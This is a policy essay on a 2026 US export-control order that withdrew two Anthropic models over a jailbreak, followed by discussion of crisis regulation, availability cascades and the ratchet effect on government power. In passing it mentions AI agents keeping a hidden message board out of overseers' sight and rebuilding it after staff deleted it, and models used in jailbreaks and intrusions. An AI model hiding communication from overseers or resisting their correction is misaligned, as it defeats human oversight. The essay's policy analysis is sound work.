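The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Under the department's regulations, if a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States who is not a permanent resident, this also counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". For example, showing a controlled design to an Indian engineer working in Seattle on a temporary visa counts as sending it to India.

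The department usually controls a product by publishing a rule. It can also tell one company privately, by letter, that a certain kind of transaction now requires a licence. Such an "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without public consultation, and the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June letter as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

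Lutnick told Anthropic that, "until further notice", it had to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He cited the Act's provision for interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation meant to keep American products away from the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia, but his order also covered Canadians and Britons. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), called a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

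It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department told businesses that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its supporters thought the department lacked that power.

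The department's best reply may be that a rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects this argument. With enough effort, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, but the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

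Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a better case if it targeted dangerous answers, because the regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items. He calls the legal framework plausible on its face. But to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would then have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block those answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

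Officials had to follow few procedures. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to consult the public and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The State, Defense and Energy departments review companies' applications for export licences, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that an "is informed" letter does not need their approval. S&P Global (2026) reported that this letter had gone through no interagency review.

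Lutnick also gave little explanation. He wrote that foreign military-intelligence users might obtain the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, but he did not say what facts led him to fear this. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent him twelve questions in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what evidence the department had, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what would have to happen before it withdrew the order. They also asked whether the department had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology.

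A company can still ask a court to rule that officials exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, did so on 23 June, when it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order.

### An order about foreigners that cut off Americans

Lutnick's order left American citizens free to use both models, but Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. An online service may know a customer's billing address and roughly where the customer's computer is, but neither establishes citizenship. Many requests also arrive through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that an American firm could break such an order without noticing if a sales or coding tool automatically passed a foreign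 employee's requests to the model. Withdrawing both models from everyone was the safe choice because the order was already in force and a breach carried penalties.

More notice might have allowed a narrower response. For example, businesses could have confirmed the nationality of their staff, and Anthropic could have kept the models running for those who qualified. Anthropic already restricted Mythos 5 to a short list of vetted organisations, so the department could have exempted them from the start, even without more notice. The department did something similar two weeks later.

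Some of the people who lost access were doing the work that the order was supposed to protect. Project Glasswing had found more than 10,000 severe software vulnerabilities before the shutdown. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and she thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings. The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that it might bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

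Nolan reports that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. French politicians took the shutdown as proof that Europe needed AI systems that no foreign government could shut off. The disruption was milder for most customers because Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed online.

The order's effect on hostile governments' access to the models is harder to judge. Anthropic already prohibited use from inside China, but Chinese users had evaded that ban before. In November 2025 the company disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used one of its tools to attack about thirty organisations. News reports in June said officials suspected that a China-linked group had also used the Fable 5 jailbreak, although it was unclear what evidence they had, and Anthropic said the White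 House had never raised the matter with it. Switching the model off would certainly stop such a group from using it, but a nationality rule would not, because people who lie about their location will also lie about their nationality.

### Two accounts of a refusal

Senior officials described the order as a last resort. "This was not something we wanted to do, but our hands were tied," one told Politico, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make the model work as a cyber weapon. He said Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. An official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the company had not taken the warning seriously enough, even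 though it knew the launch would be the first test of Trump's June order.

Anthropic denied refusing to fix anything. It said officials set a deadline without explaining the threat and gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. But the company had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and a report that it believed led to the order. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set by law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything new.

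Both sides accept that officials asked for the model to come down and that Anthropic kept it up. They disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was, and most of the public evidence on that question favours the company. Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and its first statement had mentioned only the discovery of minor vulnerabilities, not the exploit. The government has not published its own assessment. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and said a different part of the Commerce Department did such evaluations.

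Officials also gave different reasons for the order, which implied different ways of ending it. Sacks said the danger was the jailbreak, in which case Anthropic could end the emergency by fixing it. Lutnick wrote that the danger was foreign military intelligence, and if so, a fix might not be enough. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national-security systems, which might happen within a few weeks but was outside the company's control.

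Some critics suspected that the order was a punishment. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic, while Sacks denied any link to that dispute. The dispute makes the case harder to generalise from, because a company on better terms with the government might have received a longer deadline or complied with the first call.

### Why the order ended after 18 days

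Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides talked every day. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5 again. Fable 5 stayed restricted, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the main worry was who was using the model, since officials could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the exemption also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations. By then the department was deciding access mainly by whether it trusted a user's employer, rather than by the user's nationality.

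For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company says the Commerce Department's AI testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to users around the world the next day. The government had used a law about foreigners to get a safety filter improved, and none of the published changes involved checking anyone's nationality.

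Lutnick credited the joint work with Anthropic, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied his department. Both sides had reasons to settle. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would not like a company whose best products the government could switch off. A long ban could also have damaged confidence in the American AI industry, which the administration wanted to promote.

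*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), an essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, argues that the order did little for security while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained on sale, and that this made it hard to sustain. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-5.5 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model had done so more often. The availability of GPT-5.5 is a good reason to doubt the order's value, but the negotiated safeguards explain its timing better, because officials could have known about GPT-5.5 on 12 June.

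The same pressures might not end an order so quickly after a disaster. Anthropic could say that nobody had been hurt, and its customers mostly wanted the model back. If the jailbreak had helped someone shut down a city's hospitals, the commercial costs of a ban would have been similar, but few politicians would have wanted to be responsible for lifting it. Restoring service was also unusually easy because one company held both models on its own servers.

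### What stayed in place

Anthropic made four commitments when the controls ended. It said it would give the government expanded early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. It announced no end date for any of these commitments. Some extended work the company was already doing, and it had publicly supported government testing for some time, so not all of them can be attributed to the order.

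Anthropic's undertakings were not purely voluntary. In the letter withdrawing the controls, Lutnick kept the option of reimposing a licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company therefore still risked another shutdown.

Users got back a slightly different product. The new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Fable 5 passed the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it would keep refining the classifier to reduce these mistakes.

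The order also affected companies that had received no letter. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI called this a short-term step. An administration official had already said that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release, although Trump's executive order had expressly avoided a licensing system. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in *The Fable Fiasco* that the Anthropic order had created the compulsory system Trump had rejected, with even less process than the voluntary one. When a member of Congress asked in July how the government could make the next developer come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools" at its disposal.

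Those tools have still not been tested in court. Legion LegalTech dropped its suit once access returned, according to a July notice from its lawyers, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge had ruled on whether typing a question into a chatbot can be an export.

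## Why might the response be too broad or aimed at the wrong thing?

The June 2026 order took two models away from everyone because officials feared what some foreign users might do with them. Governments can choose poorly targeted measures like this even when they act in good faith. A frightening event distorts people's sense of how likely it is to happen again. Officials often have to act before anyone knows the cause, and the measures already available may come from an earlier debate about a different problem.

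### How fear outruns evidence

People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how this habit can spread fear through a whole society. In an availability cascade, each person who voices a fear makes it seem more plausible to the next. Some people join in because they know little about the risk and assume others know more. Others have doubts but keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Campaigners, companies and politicians sometimes start a cascade on purpose.

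Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a trench where a chemical company had dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste. In August 1978, after months of alarming newspaper stories, the state's health commissioner declared an emergency and tried to move pregnant women and children under two. Other residents asked how the place could be safe for them. The governor, who was fighting a close election, soon agreed to relocate 239 families. In May 1980 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that a federal study had found damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Someone had leaked the study before other scientists could review it, and they later rejected it as flawed. President Carter ordered another 700 families relocated that month. Congress then passed the Superfund law to clean up waste dumps across the country, at a cost of $1.6 billion over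 five years.

In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that 6,000 samples had shown no evidence of environmental contamination at Love Canal. Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved the site ever posed a significant risk. That may be too dismissive, since a follow-up study published in 2011 found more premature births than expected among babies born there before the evacuation. Kuran and Sunstein also accept that cascades can do good by forcing attention to a neglected danger. A cascade therefore explains why a reaction was fast and large, but doesn't show whether the fear was justified.

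A cascade makes a danger seem more likely than it is. People can also largely ignore likelihood, which Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, considers a separate error. In one experiment he describes, people said how much they would hypothetically pay to avoid a possible $20 penalty. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the answers were $7 and $10. Sunstein also asked 83 law students, again hypothetically, what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from drinking water. A tenfold increase in the risk only about doubled the average answer, from $104 to $221. The students seemed even less sensitive to the odds when he described the cancer in gruesome detail, but the difference was not statistically significant.

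Reassurance may not help much. Sunstein cites a study by the economist Kip Viscusi in which government and industry gave conflicting estimates of a risk. People put more weight on the more alarming estimate, whichever side it came from. After an AI disaster, a developer and its government could easily give conflicting estimates too.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006), in *Fear of Democracy*, object that Sunstein overlooks how far arguments about risk are arguments about values. After an attack on hospitals, some voters may want every frontier model switched off because they have misjudged the odds, and others because they don't want a few companies to hold that much power. Better statistics would address only the first group's concern.

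### Blame, haste and old proposals

Voters are more likely to notice a response to a disaster than the work that prevents one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness saved an estimated $15 of later damage. Halting too many AI models slightly inconveniences millions of people, but an official who halts too few may have to face the families of people killed in a second attack. Officials therefore have a reason to do something visible, though not necessarily something broad.

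Haste makes the problem worse because officials act before they know the facts. Carter moved the 700 families about two years before the EPA published its results. Hugging Face did not learn whose model had attacked it until five days after it disclosed the intrusion. When the facts are still missing, officials often turn to a measure that somebody has already drafted, as Kingdon's account of policy windows would predict. The EPA, for example, was working on a law about waste dumps before Love Canal became national news.

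The best-known study of this last problem concerns the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Congress passed the Act in July 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron, an energy company, and WorldCom, a telephone company. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examines four of its requirements:

- only independent directors may sit on the committee that oversees a company's audit;
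- auditors may not sell certain consulting services to the companies they audit;
- companies may not lend money to their executives;
- chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts.

Reformers had wanted the first two for years. Romano argues that the research available to Congress gave little reason to expect either to work. Of 16 studies of fully independent audit committees, ten found no improvement in company performance or in the honesty of accounts, and one had inconsistent results. Three of the remaining five had serious flaws. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee helped, but the Act only required companies to disclose whether they had one.

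Congress largely ignored this research. Share prices were falling, an election was four months away, and the scandals had discredited the accountants and executives who might have objected. Republicans dropped their own milder bill because they feared voters would see them as obstructive. "It's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy," said Senator Phil Gramm, who reluctantly supported the final bill.

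The strongest reply is *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies. Coates and Srinivasan consider the Act's main provisions to be a new board to supervise auditors and a requirement that auditors check companies' internal controls, neither of which was among Romano's four targets. Financial reporting seems to have improved after 2002, although researchers have not shown that the Act was the cause. The checks on internal controls were expensive at first, but Congress had given the new board power to relax its own requirements. After the board did so in 2007, most companies in a large survey reported meaningful savings. Whether the Act did more good than harm remains unsettled.

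John Coffee, another scholar of corporate law, argues that serious financial reform can pass only after a crash and that industry then weakens it. If he is right, waiting for a calmer moment would often mean no reform. Romano's evidence still shows that a hurried legislature can ignore good research on the measures it is adopting. Coates and Srinivasan show that such a law may work tolerably well if someone has the power to correct it.

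### How a rule for AI could miss

Officials cannot measure danger directly, so they regulate a proxy that is easier to observe and usually accompanies it. The most popular proxy for AI is training compute, the number of computing operations used to train a model. Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which competed with leading American models after training on roughly 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), reply that compute is easy to measure and that officials can know it before training begins. They would use it only as a first filter to decide which models deserve closer study.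 An emergency order that halted every model above a threshold would rely on compute for much more than this first filter.

Regulators may also be tempted to use openness as a proxy for danger, because nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, and users can strip out the safeguards. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that regulators should instead look at how much risk open models add to what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how large that added risk was. The OpenAI and Anthropic models that broke into other organisations in 2026 were all closed, so a ban on open weights would not have stopped them. A ban would make more sense after someone used a downloaded model in an attack.

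The June order used a third proxy, users' nationality, which Anthropic could not check. Such a rule is easier to defend for a model with a short list of vetted customers.

Even a good proxy may cover many harmless systems. The law professor John McGinnis opposes regulating AI for existential risk now because he thinks the rules would delay large and predictable benefits to prevent a remote harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which argues that states have a duty to regulate AI, reports his view and a related argument that regulators should wait until they know more. A disaster would weaken both arguments when applied to systems like the one that failed, but not necessarily when applied to a model that designs proteins or predicts the weather. Officials may not make that distinction. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage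 the reputation of the whole industry, including its careful firms. But frontier developers train their models in similar ways, so a model that has caused no harm may have the same flaw as the one that did.

A rule can also fit the last disaster too closely. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) calls the tendency to infer future risks only from past ones the "Lucretius problem". If the first disaster were a cyberattack, legislators might write detailed rules about hacking and leave biological weapons alone. The paper proposes that one group write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each would be. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 the government asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta.

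Past events are still the strongest evidence available, and a well-told scenario can frighten people as much as a real event. Sunstein notes that discussing an unlikely danger tends to make people worry about it more, even when most of the discussion is reassuring. That is a good reason to keep the underwriters separate from the people who write the scenarios, as the proposal does.

Rules written in a crisis may protect the companies that are already ahead. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, said in 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models. Fixed compliance costs can also protect large companies, even if nobody intends it. In a survey that Romano cites, the smallest companies expected Sarbanes-Oxley's internal-control rules to cost them about 0.9% of revenue, and the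 largest about 0.06%, though only ten small companies replied. A pause on training new models would protect incumbents more directly, since whoever had the best model that day would keep the lead. Legislators can spare small firms the fixed costs by exempting them. California, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But the rules would then not cover an exempt firm that builds something dangerous.

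A ban on offering a model to the public might also move the danger out of sight. Stix and colleagues warn in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that companies are likely to use their most advanced systems internally first, with little outside oversight. A rule that covered only public release would give companies more reason to keep those systems internal, and a ban on training could push governments towards secret projects of their own. The Soviet Union built up a huge hidden biological-weapons programme after it signed the 1972 treaty banning them. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), by contrast, treats classifying AI research as a way to reduce risk before a catastrophe. Secrecy can slow the spread of a dangerous method, but it also leaves fewer people able to notice a mistake.

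### A comparison with invented numbers

Suppose criminals use a company's AI model to shut down hospital networks, and a second attack would do $500 billion of damage. Officials put the chance of a second attack within 30 days at 1%, so the expected harm is $5 billion. They think a second attack would have a 40% chance of using the same model, a 20% chance of using another of the company's models, and a 40% chance of using a rival's. A 30-day halt would cost the public $1 billion if it covered only the same model, $4 billion if it covered all the company's models, and $20 billion if it covered every frontier model, because customers would then have nothing similar to switch to.

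Halting the one model avoids $2 billion of expected harm, or 40%, and costs $1 billion. Halting the whole company avoids $3 billion and costs $4 billion. Halting everything avoids the full $5 billion but costs $20 billion. At 1%, then, officials should halt only the one model, because the other two options cost more than the harm they avoid.

The table gives the net benefit of each choice, in billions of dollars, if their estimate is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

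| Chance of a second attack | Halt one model | Halt one company | Halt all frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −0.8 | −3.7 | −19.5 |
| 1% | +1 | −1 | −15 |
| 10% | +19 | +26 | +30 |

The best choice is to halt nothing if the probability is 0.1% and everything if it is 10%, but after a first disaster nobody could confidently tell these probabilities apart. If officials thought 1% and 10% equally likely, the average would be 5.5%, and halting the company would be the best choice, with an expected gain of $12.5 billion. That would be the wrong choice whether the true figure was 1% or 10%, but not a disastrous mistake in either case.

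The example assumes that criminals whose model goes offline won't switch to another. If they did, halting one model or one company would achieve almost nothing. The example also leaves out harm from the halt itself. Sunstein (2005) argues in *Precautions against What?* that precautions always create hazards of their own. Hospitals, for instance, might be using one of the halted models to find security flaws in their networks.

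### Too narrow or too late

Governments also make the opposite mistake of acting only after the harm is done. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* points out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, then the country's deadliest air disaster. Congress reformed financial regulation only after unemployment had peaked in the Great Recession. In both cases the country was intact enough to learn from what had happened, which might not be true after an AI system had escaped human control.

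The FAA itself later reacted too narrowly. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. The agency let the aircraft keep flying and told airlines to add instructions to the flight manual. That December, its analysts estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, killing 157 people. Other countries then grounded the aircraft, and the United States followed, keeping it out of service for 20 months. Fear of blame for inaction evidently had not pushed the agency into a broad response after the first crash. Grounding a popular aircraft has obvious costs, which the manufacturer and airlines could point out.

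Probability neglect can also lead people to ignore a risk. They often sort risks into safe and unsafe, and treat the small ones as zero. In one study that Sunstein describes, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. A risk of one in 500,000 may not be worth one person's attention, but across 200 million people it means about 400 deaths. Homeowners buy earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then gradually let it lapse. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein even treats the availability heuristic as part of the remedy, because people take more precautions when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong.

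No AI disaster on that scale has happened, so nobody has one to remember. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, sees availability bias and overconfidence in a young industry with many venture-backed start-ups. Because people judge a risk by how easily they recall examples, the founders may underrate the risk of a catastrophe now, and the public would overrate it a week after the first one.

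OpenAI's first response to its agents' hidden message board in July 2026 was also too narrow. Staff wiped the files, and the agents rebuilt the board. A government could make the same mistake by ordering a developer to block one jailbreak when the underlying weakness allows hundreds, or by punishing one hospital-software supplier for a fault in the general-purpose model its product uses.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives a reason to worry about that last case. It models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use. The two agree in advance how to share the revenue, and each can invest in safety and performance. A weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no rule, because the developer can leave safety work to the specialist,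 which is legally required to do it. A stronger rule covering both firms can leave them both better off, because each can then rely on the other's effort. This is a mathematical result, not a finding about real companies. But after an accident, the product would probably carry the specialist's name, which would make it politically easy to regulate only specialists.

### When a broad first order is reasonable

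On the morning of 11 September 2001, the FAA ordered every civilian aircraft over the United States to land. Almost all of the roughly 4,500 planes in the air were harmless. But controllers could not tell which other planes might have been hijacked, and thousands of people could have died if they had taken an hour to investigate. Commercial flights resumed two days later.

A broad first order against AI models would be reasonable in similar circumstances, when officials do not know which systems are dangerous, waiting to find out could be catastrophic, and they can undo the order quickly. Sunstein criticizes worst-case thinking but allows that people may be right to focus on the worst case when they cannot assign probabilities at all. Even then, officials have to consider the worst harm the halt could cause as well as the worst harm from an attack.

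Suppose, in the hospital example, that investigators do not yet know which of four companies' models the criminals used, but expect to find out in three days. Suppose also that each company is equally likely to be the source, and that a second attack, which has a 2% chance of happening within those three days, would use the same company's models. The expected harm from a second attack in that time is then $10 billion. Halting all four companies for three days would cost $2 billion, a tenth of the 30-day figure, for a net gain of $8 billion. Halting only one company, chosen by a guess, would avoid a quarter of the expected harm, for a net gain of $2.1 billion.

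If the chance were really 0.2%, the same broad halt would lose $1 billion, so it is still a gamble, but it risks much less money than a 30-day halt. Once investigators have identified the company, its three rivals should be allowed to restart unless there is evidence that their models share the flaw.

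## Does government power stay higher after a crisis?

A broad emergency order does limited harm if officials withdraw it once they know the facts. The main reason to doubt that they will is the ratchet effect, the tendency of government power to stay higher after a crisis than it was before. Its best-known defender, the American economic historian Robert Higgs, argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that the two world wars and the Great Depression each left the US government with more control over the economy than it would otherwise have had.

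Researchers have tested this claim mostly on public spending, because governments publish long records of it. But a sweeping emergency power can cost almost nothing. The June 2026 order, for example, cut off two AI models worldwide but would barely change federal spending. It therefore matters whether a predicted ratchet is in spending, agencies or legal powers.

### Higgs's five phases

Higgs (2009), in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism*, a short restatement of the theory, divides each episode into five phases:

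- Normality before the crisis: government grows slowly, because almost every important proposal has opponents strong enough to block or weaken it.
- Expansion: a frightened public demands that officials "do something" but rarely knows what. Officials adopt plans they already had, and interest groups stop blocking one another's favourite measures.
- Maturity: the people running the new programmes adjust them, defend their budgets and try to make themselves hard to remove.
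- Retrenchment: the danger passes, the public tires of the burdens, and the government gives up much of what it took.
- Normality after the crisis: government grows at an ordinary rate again, but from a higher starting point.

The theory therefore allows government power to fall a long way after a crisis. Higgs claims only that it stays indefinitely above the level it would have reached without the crisis. If power returned to that level after twenty years, the crisis would have had a long but temporary effect.

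Higgs gives two reasons why the gap stays open. One is that some people profit from the emergency measures. A legislative committee, the agency it oversees and the businesses that benefit can form what political scientists call an "iron triangle". All three lose if the programme ends, and people fight harder to keep a benefit than to win it. They may also find the programme a new purpose. The War Finance Corporation, which had steered money to American war industries, turned to financing exports after the armistice of 1918.

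The other reason is ideology. During a crisis, people discover that controls they had dreaded are bearable. Elections still take place, newspapers still appear, and warnings about tyranny begin to look exaggerated. Officials also get better at running the controls. Higgs recalls that young men in the 1950s thought of military conscription much as they thought of drunk drivers, as something bad that might happen to them. People who have grown used to a power are less likely to object when the government wants it again.

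Higgs also thinks a ratchet depends on ideology, because the public must already look to government first in an emergency. During the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland's administration was committed to sound money and stayed on the gold standard despite losing much political support, and federal power grew little. This condition fits the history, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a defender can always explain a crisis that didn't lastingly expand government by saying the public lacked the required ideology.

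### What spending figures miss

Higgs distinguishes how much a government spends from how many decisions it controls. A government that doubles its army by offering better pay is doing more of a traditional job. If it conscripts the soldiers instead, it gains a new kind of authority, even though its lower spending may make it look smaller.

Suppose an army needs 100,000 soldiers and could attract enough volunteers by paying $60,000 a year, for a total of $6 billion. If the government instead conscripts them and pays $20,000 each, the budget shows only $2 billion, and the conscripts bear the other $4 billion in lost wages. Price controls and compulsory purchases hide costs in a similar way. Higgs thinks governments choose such methods partly because voters notice a tax bill more readily.

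Spending figures also miss unused powers. A law that lets a minister seize factories costs nothing until a minister invokes it. Higgs ranks the ways to make a crisis measure last, from weakest to strongest: new staff, new policies, new agencies, new statutes and new court decisions. Yet a Supreme Court ruling, which falls in the strongest category, may add nothing to the budget.

In an essay for Econlib, an economics website, Higgs accepts that no single measure captures the true size of government. Employment is also an imperfect measure. *Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) suggests that federal growth may look moderate even though the number of people working for the various parts of American government has risen dramatically. Higgs thinks an ideal index of government power would also show a ratchet, but nobody has built one, so he relies on detailed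 histories of laws, agencies and court cases. Critics reply that those histories reflect Higgs's strongly free-market idea of what counts as an intrusion.

### How much of an increase remains?

The British economists Peacock and Wiseman had described a similar pattern a generation earlier. *War-Related and Defense Expenditures* (1961) found that real government spending per person in Britain peaked during the two world wars, and that the peaks separated "plateaus at ascending levels". Government spending was about 12% of national product before the First World War, about a quarter in the 1920s and more than a third in the 1950s.

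Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect and explained it mainly through taxes. In ordinary times, the level of tax people consider tolerable limits government spending. War makes them willing to accept higher taxes, and when it ends, the government can keep some of the extra revenue and spend it on other things, including social problems that the war exposed.

To test such a claim, a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without the crisis. The share of the increase that remains is then:

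Share retained = (*A* − *T*) / (*P* − *T*)

Here *A* is the level after the crisis, *P* is the peak, and *T* is the level that the pre-crisis trend predicts for the date when *A* is measured. Suppose government spending is 10% of national income before a war, 30% at the peak and 15% some years afterwards, when the pre-war trend would have raised it to 14% anyway. The share retained is (15 − 14) / (30 − 14), or about 6%. Using the original 10% instead of the trend would give (15 − 10) / (30 − 10), or 25%.

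Small disagreements about the trend can reverse the answer. If the old trend predicted 12%, the share retained would be about 17%. If it predicted 16%, the share would be about −7%, and the war would seem to have left government slightly smaller.

The choice of end date matters just as much. US federal spending was 9.6% of GDP in 1940, reached about 42.7% during the Second World War and fell to 11.3% in 1948. Only about 5% of the wartime increase remained, even with no allowance for a trend. By 1955 spending had risen to about 17% of GDP, which would put the remaining share of the increase at 22%. But by then the United States had fought in Korea and begun an arms race with the Soviet Union, which most economists would call a new crisis. Higgs suspects that it was partly a continuation of the old one, since military leaders who faced drastic cuts in 1945 had good reason to perceive a new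 threat.

By 1940, the Depression had already raised federal spending from its 1930 level of about 3% of GDP, so 1940 was not a normal year. A researcher who extended the 1930s trend into the 1940s would be using one crisis as the baseline for another.

### What the spending studies found

Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, used data going back to 1836 to test British government spending as a share of GDP for structural breaks, which are lasting changes in how a series behaves. They found four, two of which coincided with major social upheavals, as the displacement effect predicts. A crisis can therefore shift spending for a long time, but the other two breaks need another explanation.

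The size of the crisis also seems to matter. Two political scientists who studied Britain, the United States, France and Japan reported in 1985 that global wars tended to leave government spending permanently higher, while smaller wars generally did not. The finding is important for AI because many plausible first disasters would be closer in scale to a small war or an industrial accident than to a world war.

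The American economist Gordon Tullock rejected the ratchet as a general explanation. His Econlib encyclopedia entry, *Government Spending*, pointed out that it could not explain why US spending was stable as a share of national product for so long before 1929, or why it had grown steadily since 1953. The steady growth is not much of a problem for Higgs, who never claimed that all growth came from crises. The earlier stability is harder for him to explain, because spending should have stayed visibly higher after the First World War. Higgs can reply that the war left legal precedents that later governments used, but that is a claim about legal powers rather than spending. *Endogenous Ratcheting* (Novak, 2025) defends the ratchet and disputes the common view that recent decades were a time of austerity.

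### Cowen and the Swedish problem

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks most of the growth in government would have happened without any wars. His main example is Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars, had a relatively mild depression in the 1930s, and still ended up with one of the largest governments in the rich world. Many Western governments were also growing before 1914, and many grew quickly in the 1970s after a calm and prosperous decade. Cowen attributes much of the growth to technologies such as railways, telephones and modern record-keeping, which made it practical to tax and administer a whole population.

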